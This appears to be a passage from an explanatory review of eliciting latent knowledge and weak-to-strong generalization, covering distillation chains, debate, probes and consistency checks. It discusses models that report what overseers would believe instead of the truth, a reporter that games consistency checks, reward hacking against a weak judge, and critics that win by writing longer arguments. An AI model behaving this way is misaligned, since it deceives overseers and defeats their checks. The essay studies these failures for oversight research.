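Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a more accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, they trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores each piece of text by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. They first trained a teacher with half a billion parameters by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. They then compared using it to teach larger models directly with passing its skill up a chain of intermediate models.

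All eight of their chains did slightly worse than direct teaching. With the standard objective, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 76.8% when taught through a chain of every size and 77.7% when taught directly. At three billion parameters, the scores were 60.4% and 61.4%. The intermediate teacher for the three-billion-parameter student scored 53.0%, far above the original teacher's 39.8%, but its student still did worse than the one the original teacher taught directly. The differences are small and come from single training runs, but they are consistent.

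A comparison outside the chains also shows that a more accurate teacher is not always a better one. Bao and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.5% when taught by a fully trained small model that scored 63.6%, but at 73.8% when taught by a larger model that was stopped early in its training and scored 66.0%. For the chains, they suggest that every stage may act as a bottleneck that passes on only some of the original teacher's useful features.

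Chains do better when researchers remove doubtful labels along the way. *Trust Functions* reports a chess chain from a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor to a 14-billion-parameter student. With unfiltered labels, the chain raised the last student only from 38.1% to 39.1%, but even correct labels gave only 40.0%. With labels chosen by a trained filter, the student reached 44.1% in one step and 48.2% through the chain. A single step from an 8-billion-parameter supervisor gave 46.1%.

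The filtered chain is weaker evidence about unaided bootstrapping because the filter had learned from puzzles with known answers in the same collection. The chain's large lead over training on correct labels also comes mostly from which puzzles the filter selects. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles in the one-step experiment but replaced their labels with the dataset's correct moves, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before.

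### What the counterexamples predict for a chain

Burns and colleagues trace bootstrapping to earlier alignment proposals, including some of Christiano's, but its match with ELK's strategies for better labels is inferred and only partial. Both approaches aim to produce correct labels for cases the original supervisor would get wrong. AI assistance and imitative generalization do this by giving people a better model of the world, but a chain of intermediate models passes along only labels, so the people who supervise the first model gain no new understanding.

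This difference changes which counterexamples apply. The slowness of science does not hold back a chain, because every supervisor in it learns by gradient descent. The smaller models also add little computation. If each model takes a tenth as much as the next, all the smaller ones together take about 11% as much as the largest.

Bootstrapping can still produce a human simulator. If the first student learns to report what people would believe, although it has the information to do better, its labels will describe human beliefs, and training on them won't push the next student to answer differently. The human simulator counterexample therefore predicts that the last student will simulate the last supervisor in the chain and so, indirectly, the people at the beginning. The ontology counterexample predicts that gains will stop where a larger model represents the answer in concepts that no earlier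 model had, because no label in the chain depends on those concepts.

None of these chain experiments properly tests the first prediction, because they report the students' accuracy and not which mistakes the students inherit. To test it, researchers would have to compare how often the last student repeats the first supervisor's mistakes with how often a student trained directly by that supervisor does. Bao and colleagues' results are consistent with accumulating mistakes, but also with their own explanation that useful features of the original teacher get lost.

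Imitation is easier to see in a one-step experiment from the same study, in which Bao and colleagues fine-tuned larger models for one pass on solutions written by the smallest teacher. Every student's score fell to near the teacher's, and the largest student lost 32 percentage points. On-policy distillation afterward did not repair the damage, and its best score stayed 19.4 points below that of a student that had skipped the fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if the students had learned to simulate the teacher, although similar scores don't prove that they failed on the same problems.

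The prediction about missing concepts remains untested. People can already state the correct answers to chess puzzles and school mathematics, and small models can learn from those answers. In the 2023 chess chains, accuracy was still rising at the size of GPT-4, but this gives little evidence about tasks where the larger model uses concepts that the smaller models lack.

### Helping the weak supervisor with debate

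Debate matches ELK's AI assistance more closely, because the original supervisor stays in place and receives more information. The match is still partial, because ELK assumes that the assistance works as intended and yields correct labels, while in the experiments arguments can be misleading and judges can be mistaken.

An early version of *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had two auxiliary models argue for and against each proposed answer to a science question. The weak supervisor read their final arguments before labeling the answer for the student.

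In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argue opposite sides for three turns. The researchers added the transcripts to the training examples for the supervisor, Qwen-7B, which learned from correct labels. They trained four such supervisors on separately generated debates and used the average of their predictions as the label for the Qwen-14B student. The table shows accuracy in percent, with PGR in the last column.

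| Dataset | Weak supervisor without debate | Naive student | Student with debate-assisted labels | Strong ceiling | PGR, naive to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44 to 77 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51 to 69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30 to 57 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35 to 70 |

The gains in PGR are large because the gaps between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model are tiny. Debate raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. On AnthropicHH, a dataset of human preferences, even the ceiling model was barely better than guessing, so the doubled PGR there means very little.

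Averaging several supervisors also accounted for much of the gain. With a single debate-trained supervisor, PGR was 50% on SciQ and 35% on AnthropicHH, where it was no better than naive fine-tuning. Four supervisors that shared the same debates reached 53% and 45%. Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of arguments matters, and that one small model may be unable to make full use of a long debate. Every version used debate transcripts, so the comparison does not show how much averaging would have achieved without them.

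Whether debate improves the labels depends on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, 2024) reports that debate clearly beat direct question answering when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but that results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at the case without hidden information. A strong model solved coding or logic problems, a second copy criticized the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer with no critic. Debate improved the judge's labels for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came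 from rejecting wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

For the other two pairs, debate had no effect. Their critics were no better than their judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's argument instead of checking it. In one pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

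A judge that relies on a critic also tends to accept the critic's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge in one of the successful pairs had a recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of this drop, but it is consistent with the limit Christiano and colleagues describe, that assistants can improve labels only as far as they can make the facts clear. The experiment didn't train a student on the labels, so it can't show whether a student would learn to simulate the assisted judge.

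Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the stronger model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using reinforcement learning to reward a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model for mathematics solutions that a weaker, fixed judge accepted. Without debate, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This resembles the SmartVault's search for plans that produce good footage. When the same model also acted as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

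Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the student trained without debate. PGR is usually measured from the supervisor's own score, here the judge's 66.7%, and by that measure debate raises recovery from about 56% to 76%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because an overseer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

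The supervisor can also leave the final decision to the student. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes the strong model's answer, and the strong model revises it. The critiques improved the strong model both when it only received them and when researchers used them to train it. The weak model doesn't need to know the right answer, though a misleading critique can still do harm.

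Debate can also create new ways to fool the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this and were necessary for the debate to work, but they also kept the critic from giving explanations that might have helped the judge. Christiano and colleagues could set such problems aside because they assumed honest assistants.

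## Generative fine-tuning, salience and priors that favor direct translation

Generative fine-tuning changes the student before it sees any labels, whereas debate changes the labels and the confidence loss changes how strongly they influence the student. Burns and colleagues trained students further on relevant text, hoping to make the right concept easier for weak labels to elicit.

### The hope that translation comes naturally

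The ELK strategy of training on easy questions similarly relies on the hope that a model will report a fact it already represents more readily than it will work out what a person would say. Since easy questions alone can't rule out a human simulator, Christiano and colleagues note that the strategy also needs either regularization or a hypothesis about which reporters gradient descent tends to find. They add that some people who are optimistic about alignment seem to assume easy questions will be enough in practice, even for very intelligent systems.

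One reason for this optimism is John Wentworth's hypothesis of natural abstractions. It holds that different systems that learn to predict the world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarize the information that helps predict distant things. Knowing whether the diamond is on its pedestal helps predict what will happen elsewhere in the SmartVault, but the position of each carbon atom hardly matters. Burns and colleagues cite Wentworth for the idea that neural networks develop such abstractions and that these are easier to elicit. Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* applies similar reasoning to human values, and gives only about a 10% chance that deep learning produces aligned AI without special effort, a much broader outcome than honest answers about a diamond.

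For ELK, the hope depends on two premises: that the predictor represents the diamond's presence in a form close to the human concept, and that training finds this representation more easily than one of what people would say. If the first premise is true, translation stays simple however large the predictor becomes, so the counterexample to the complexity penalty doesn't arise.

The natural abstractions hypothesis supports only the first premise. Human beliefs are also useful for prediction, at least for a model that learns from what people write, so they may be a natural abstraction too. Because people supply the labels, their beliefs will fit the labels at least as well as the facts do.

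Christiano and colleagues treat even the first premise as an open question. They think language models may use mostly human concepts, but some of their computation may have no short explanation in human terms. Models could also become harder to understand as they become more capable than people.

### Practice on text without labels

A concept is salient to a model if it is readily available in the model's internal representations. Training on unlabeled text can make a concept salient. Burns and colleagues give the example of a language model that develops a clear internal representation of sentiment when trained to predict online reviews. This is presumably because happy and unhappy reviewers choose different words.

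They tried the idea on reward modeling, where naive fine-tuning had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap:

1. They took the ChatGPT comparison data, in which each request or conversation comes with at least two candidate responses.
2. They trained the student to predict the text of every response, ignoring which ones people had preferred.
3. They fine-tuned the student on the weak supervisor's preference labels as before.

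The extra practice raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Because it also improves models trained on correct labels, Burns and colleagues used a ceiling model that had received the same practice to measure the gap. When they also used correct labels to stop training at the best moment, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, comparable to their results on language tasks and chess.

The adjusted ceiling doesn't fully separate better elicitation from a better student, because the supervisors did not get the extra practice. Suppose a supervisor scores 62%, the student 63% and the ceiling model 70%, for a PGR of 12.5%. If the practice adds two points to both the student and the ceiling model, PGR rises to (65 − 62) / (72 − 62) = 30%, even though the student is still seven points below its ceiling. An increase in PGR like the one Burns and colleagues report could therefore come partly from a general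 improvement in the student.

Burns and colleagues also warn that the fine-tuning text may leak information. It should not reveal the preference labels, since it includes even the responses that people ranked worst. But people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the student could learn from them what a good answer looks like. Some of the gain would then come from new information rather than knowledge the student already had. They suggest collecting responses only from weaker models, but leave this to future work.

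The nearest counterpart to generative fine-tuning in ELK is the complexity penalty, since both rely on direct translation being simple. Generative fine-tuning could help by making the right concept easier to locate, which would shorten the translation.

### What the linear probes found

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues measured salience by how accurately a linear probe could read the correct answer from a model's final activations. The table shows average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks.

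| Training after pretraining | Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Linear probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Linear probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The model's own output | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and the model fine-tuned on correct labels. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. So on some questions the student answered wrongly even though a simple classifier could read the right answer from its activations, which is the kind of mismatch ELK is about.

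Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier research on misleading cues. Models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while still representing the intended concept in a form that a linear classifier can recover. They suggest first fine-tuning the student on weak labels, to make the right concept more linear, and then eliciting it with a simpler probe-based technique.

The second stage still faces the original problem, because the experiment trained the probe on correct labels. With only weak labels, the probe might find the supervisor's answer instead, especially since the student has just been trained to give that answer. None of the comparisons measured how easily a probe could read the supervisor's answer. Weak fine-tuning may have made both the correct answer and the supervisor's answer more salient, and it may have had a larger effect on the supervisor's.

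Middle layers might suit the second stage better than the final activations. In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes on middle layers were less likely to switch to tracking the model's upcoming output.

Prompting gives another indication of salience. Burns and colleagues prompted models with five correctly answered examples on seven language tasks, without fine-tuning. Most models did poorly, but the largest came close to fine-tuned models on many tasks, so a few examples were enough to convey the right concept. Burns and colleagues expect that seeing similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than fine-tuning. Accuracy fell when they used weak labels in the prompt, so salience did not fully protect the models from misleading examples.

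### When human beliefs are salient too

Human writing records what its writers believed as well as what happened. If a language model has to predict the log of a guard who watches the SmartVault's camera, the best prediction after an undetectable theft is that the guard will write that the diamond is safe. To predict such logs well, the model has to represent what the guard believes, and more training on them would probably make that belief more salient.

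A reporter could then read the guard's belief from the predictor instead of building its own model of the guard. In an appendix on weight sharing, Christiano and colleagues note that the predictor already needs a good model of human behavior. They think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse that model if developers train the reporter and predictor together.

The translator can lose its advantage in simplicity if the simulator reuses a model of human reasoning that the predictor already contains. Suppose it takes 1,000 parameters to specify that model and 200 to specify the translation. A simulator that has to build its own model is then five times as complex as the translator. If the simulator can instead use 20 parameters to read the conclusion of the predictor's model, it is a tenth as complex as the translator.

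Christiano had this version of the problem in mind in earlier writing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also emphasizes that the predictor's model of the world includes the human overseer. The ELK report focuses instead on a reporter that builds its own model of people. That counterexample needs fewer assumptions because it applies even when the predictor contains no model of people. It is also harder to overcome because, even if the reporter cannot reuse the predictor's model of people, building one may still be simpler than translating.

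Reuse seems the more likely problem for language models, because they learn mainly from human writing. When fine-tuning changes the whole student, nothing keeps the part that answers questions separate from the part that predicts what people say.

Christiano and colleagues mention two partial safeguards. If a single neuron seems to represent the diamond's presence, researchers could study how it relates to other neurons to check whether it represents a person's belief instead. Developers could also train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor has less information about what human evaluators can detect. Generative fine-tuning on text by those evaluators would give the predictor more of that information.

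If the text reflects the supervisor's mistakes and the student can learn the pattern in them, generative fine-tuning should make the student repeat more of those mistakes after it is trained on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the prediction, because people and possibly stronger models wrote the responses, while a small model supplied the labels. Training on the responses probably taught the student little about the small model's mistakes. Their proposal to collect responses only from weaker models would come closer to testing it, especially if the model that supplies the labels also wrote the responses. But a model's writing may not show the mistakes it makes when judging responses.

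A more direct test would have the supervisor explain its verdicts on a separate set of questions. Researchers would train one copy of the student to predict these explanations, and a second to predict similar explanations with the same error rate but no consistent pattern of errors. A third copy would get no extra training. All three would then train on the same weak labels. The counterexample predicts that the first copy will repeat the supervisor's mistakes most often. Probes for the correct answer and for the supervisor's answer, before and after the training on explanations, would show whether the supervisor's answer had become more salient.

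The closest 2023 experiment put the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, which reduced PGR almost to zero. It doesn't show whether training on the supervisor's text would have the same effect.

### Choosing among latent concepts

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong model as a mixture of concepts. The model samples concept *k* with probability α*ₖ* and, for an input *x*, outputs β*ₖ* · *x* plus noise, where β*ₖ* is a list of weights. One concept is the wanted one, and a biased supervisor uses a distorted version of it, with weights β*w*.

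They prove that fine-tuning on a biased supervisor's labels has a limit that more data cannot remove. If η measures how strongly training pulls the student back toward its original state, the student's expected squared error is at least

[1 / (1 + η)]² × (supervisor's squared bias) + [η / (1 + η)]² × (original model's squared bias).

When η is 0, the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias, and when η is very large, it keeps its own. If both squared biases are 0.4 and η is 1, the error is at least 0.2, so the student may do better than either model, but its error doesn't shrink to zero. If the supervisor is noisy but unbiased, ordinary fine-tuning can reach the right answer with enough data.

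Their alternative is to use the weak labels to identify the concept, then replace them. The researchers put some weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt and have it answer the remaining training questions. They then fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers. In their theory, the examples in the prompt change the weight of each concept to

α*ₖ* × exp(−Σ*ⱼ* (*yⱼ* − β*ₖ* · *xⱼ*)²),

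where *yⱼ* is the weak label for example *xⱼ*. Concepts that fit the examples badly lose weight quickly. The bound on the student's final error has one term that shrinks as the number of refined answers grows. For each unwanted concept it also has a term equal to that concept's initial odds against the wanted one, multiplied by e^(−*n*ρ). Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and ρ is larger when the supervisor's rule is closer to the wanted concept. If an unwanted concept starts out nine times as likely as the wanted one and ρ is 0.1, 50 examples reduce its term from 9 to about 0.06.

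The assumptions exclude a human simulator. Somerstep and colleagues require the concepts to be orthogonal, meaning their lists of weights don't overlap, and the supervisor's weights to overlap only with the wanted concept. A simulator would be a concept with the supervisor's own weights, so it would overlap completely with the supervisor and partly with the wanted concept.

Adding a simulator to the formula reverses the result. More weak examples then make the wrong concept more likely, because the simulator fits the supervisor's labels better than the truth does. Suppose the truth's squared error on the labels averages 0.2 more per example than the simulator's. After 50 examples, the odds of the simulator against the truth have risen by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even if the simulator started with a thousandth of the truth's weight, it would end up about 22 times as likely as the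 truth.

In their main experiment, small models answered questions in the style of a pirate, and the strong model had to learn the style without learning the small models' factual errors. For example, Falcon-7B named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. With weakly labeled examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the same style but correctly named Paul Newman.

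The table gives average scores for GPT-4o-mini with four different supervisors on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA. GPT-4o graded content and style from 1 to 10.

| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refining the labels through prompts | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Bootstrapping taught the style equally well but damaged the content much more. The researchers could not change the loss that OpenAI used for fine-tuning, so in place of the confidence loss they paired each question with two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. This kept most of the strong model's accuracy but weakened the new style.

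Fine-tuning on refined labels made GPT-3.5 Turbo more accurate on mathematics problems, but fine-tuning on unrefined labels often made it less accurate. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined labels.

The experiments include no strong competing simulator either. The two OpenAI models usually answer questions accurately by default, and their training probably gave little reward for learning Falcon-7B's particular mistakes. Human misconceptions would be a harder test, because language models are trained on many examples of them.

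### Learning from a nearly correct supervisor

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes how training could make roughly located knowledge precise. In its model, the true reward is a sum of parts, one per task, each depending on a single direction in the input. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the target direction to a subspace without identifying it exactly. In the paper's simulation, this subspace has 128 dimensions out of 1,024.

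The student generates inputs that lie mostly in this subspace, and a small supervisor specialized in the target task scores them. The student then trains on a nonlinear transformation of those scores. The paper proves that many of the target neurons come to point almost exactly in the right direction. The number of training steps grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), where *s* is the dimension of the subspace, and hardly depends on the size of the full input. Under further conditions, the student also keeps what it has learned about other tasks.

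In the simulation, target neurons with suitable starting positions reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for the other task kept an alignment of about 1 with their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target task's correct rewards did not learn the task in 20 million steps, and it pulled the other task's neurons toward the target direction. The two methods also used different inputs, and only the weak-label method transformed its labels, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

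The student does not correct its supervisor on the target task. The analysis assumes that the supervisor is already nearly right, and the student's alignment error cannot fall below the largest of three quantities:

- the error in the supervisor's output
- the error in the supervisor's direction
- the share of inputs from outside the target task

The student surpasses its supervisor by retaining knowledge the supervisor never had about other tasks. On the target task, imitating the supervisor and answering truthfully are almost the same, so the theorem cannot show whether training would favor imitation or truthful answers when the two differ.

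The third quantity suggests that generative fine-tuning on relevant text might help by making the student generate more inputs from the target task. In the simulation, 10% of inputs came from outside that task. Reducing that share to 5% would halve the lowest error the student could reach, provided that the supervisor's own errors were smaller still. According to the paper, such fine-tuning could also pull neurons for other tasks toward the target subspace, where later training would disturb them more.

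Two other theories from 2025 make different assumptions about what the student already knows. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani's nonlinear analysis assumes the student knows one direction exactly and follows a single training step. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* has no pretrained knowledge, so it improves by learning a new feature rather than by eliciting an old one. A theory of weight sharing would need to start the student with a feature for the truth and another for the supervisor's answer, then work out which of them training on weak labels strengthens.

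## Consistency constraints

If a model represents both the truth and what its supervisor would say, a single answer may not show which of the two a reporter is using, but several answers together might. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose running the same predictor on many inputs and penalizing the reporter when its answers are inconsistent with each other.

### Comparing answers about different scenes

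Suppose that on two nights the vault's AI takes almost the same actions and the cameras record almost the same footage. On both nights a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, but on the first a glove appears at the edge of the picture. A direct translator reports tampering on both nights. A human simulator reports it only on the first, because the second night's footage would not make a viewer suspicious. Each of the simulator's answers looks reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency is visible only when someone compares them.

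The simulator processes each input separately and gives the answer that would convince a person about that input. Once training also scores how answers relate to each other, the simulator has to account for other inputs it might have received. If developers choose those inputs at random, the simulator can't predict which ones matter, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Answering honestly could then take the least computation.

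Christiano and colleagues compare consistency constraints to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can plan the most convincing reply to each question. Two provers who can't communicate must give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore check many more claims by questioning two provers separately.

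The algorithm in their appendix turns the idea into a training penalty:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, such as where the diamond is, and list all its possible values.
2. Have the predictor simulate many situations, and ask the reporter which value fits each one best.
3. Count the answers to get a probability for each value.
4. Have a person score how implausible those probabilities are, and add the score to the reporter's loss.

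Christiano and colleagues are more interested in conditional probabilities, such as how often the diamond is safe given some other event. They would also look for tests that a bad reporter is likely to fail, since random tests would be inefficient.

Their worked example concerns a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. In general, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that tampering makes the theft invisible, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it assigns a 49% chance to tampering after these sequences. People can see the memory access but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%.

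After the memory access, the predictor forecasts normal-looking footage about 50% of the time. The human simulator has to explain that footage with the human's model, in which a successful defense and tampering are equally likely and very rarely happen together. It therefore assigns about 25% to each.

| After the memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
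| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's chance of both, but their other figures imply about 0.25%. With either figure, tampering and safety are strongly negatively correlated in the simulator's answers but not in the translator's. Penalizing such correlations would favor the translator, without requiring anyone to know on which nights a theft took place.

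The correlation can also be positive, depending on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Developers would determine the direction by asking the reporter about four yes-or-no facts (the memory access, tampering, safety, and whether the diamond looks safe) and using its answers to estimate how often each of the 16 combinations occurs. They would then penalize whichever correlation a simulator would produce.

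### A reporter that plays to look consistent

The counterexample is a reporter that learns what the checks test. It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for groups of facts where those answers would show a suspicious correlation, and changes enough answers to offset the correlation and pass the checks. It still reports no tampering in cases where people can't detect it.

The cheating reporter could even score better than an honest one. The human's model of the world contains systematic errors, so honest answers will sometimes look odd to a person, but the cheating reporter can overcorrect until none of its answers do. Christiano and colleagues say they have little idea whether this problem is fatal to consistency-based approaches.

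Cheating must also take little computation, because otherwise a penalty on computation time would favor honesty. Most of the computation involves only the human's model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. But finding where the human's expectations are wrong seems to require running the predictor on several inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model of intermediate size could do this instead. If the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor a trillion times *N*, running the intermediate model a thousand times takes about one 500-millionth as much computation as one pass through the predictor.

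They suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as the expectation that simple models that have worked before will keep working. But they describe this argument as far from watertight, and think some check may give direct translation a large computational advantage.

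### Rewording the question

Burns and colleagues tried one consistency method in their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. They had the strong student rephrase each input, and added a loss term that rewarded it for giving the same prediction for both versions. They found no improvement on the language datasets they selected. This test was preliminary, as were their tests of regularizers.

The idea came from self-supervised image learning, where a model learns useful features by giving similar outputs for altered copies of a picture. The ELK penalty has a different rationale. Rewording a question about the diamond changes neither where the diamond is nor what a viewer believes, so a perfect human simulator would incur no penalty. The term can correct only answers that depend on how a question is worded. The failure of this test is therefore almost no evidence about comparisons between scenes,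 so the match is only nominal.

### Contrast-consistent search

The answer to a question can also be checked against the answer to its negation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to search for knowledge without labels, in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Collin Burns later led the weak-to-strong experiments. CCS keeps the language model fixed and uses a small probe to read its activations, much as ELK's reporter reads the predictor.

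CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word. It then fits a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, the loss on each question is

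(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower probability toward 0. With the second term alone, the probe could label both statements false. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8.

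Burns, Ye and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe could still find correct answers when the model gave fewer of them.

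The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is true. In their evaluation, the researchers used correct labels to pick whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested using conjunctions (statements joined by "and") to identify the true group without labels. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

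A human simulator satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond but the footage looks normal, and the question is whether the diamond is safe. A truthful probe gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", while a probe that reads what a viewer would say gives the reverse. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the lower one is 0, so the loss is 0. A probe that answers "yes" on Tuesdays and "no" on other days also has a loss of 0.

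Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove this in general in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and each set has zero loss. A second theorem covers probes that aren't fully confident, using a corrected loss that treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically. Replacing both probabilities for a question with one minus their value reverses the probe's answer without changing this loss, so any probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers.

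The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. The probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Many features satisfy the loss, and there is no stated reason why CCS would find truth rather than one of the others.

The table compares the three kinds of check. Only a comparison in which the truth and the viewer's opinion change differently can distinguish the two reporters.

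| Pair of inputs | Correct answer | Viewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A question and the same question reworded | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A statement and its negation | Reverses | Reverses |
| Two thefts, only one of them visible | Stays the same | Changes |

CCS is therefore at most a partial match for the ELK penalty. Both train an added reporter and are meant to use consistency to single out the truth. But the ELK penalty depends on relationships between situations that a simulator gets wrong, while CCS tests one that a simulator gets right.

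### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features unsupervised probes find in practice. Besides CCS, they used two methods that do not rely on consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and *k*-means sorts the data into clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds on three language models, the largest of which was Chinchilla (70 billion parameters).

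In the first experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and *k*-means had learned to tell the two words apart instead, as had many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer. One model with extra training in following instructions showed an effect this clear only when the prompt repeated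 Alice's view several times.

This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. Each prompt contains Alice's verdict and ends with a proposed answer, so the probe may only detect whether the two words match. It would then predict Alice's opinion without reading any representation of what she believes.

Their third experiment avoids this problem. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly except on companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would have given, though they stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and *k*-means mostly predicted the correct topic.

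That result is closer to ELK, because the probe follows an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. However, Alice gives wrong answers deliberately and on only one topic, whereas a person watching the SmartVault gives them because evidence is missing.

Two further experiments weaken the case that CCS works because of its consistency term. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. A method that read the model's knowledge should not depend on such an instruction. CCS and PCA, which does not use consistency, also gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. Scott Emmons had earlier found that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS.

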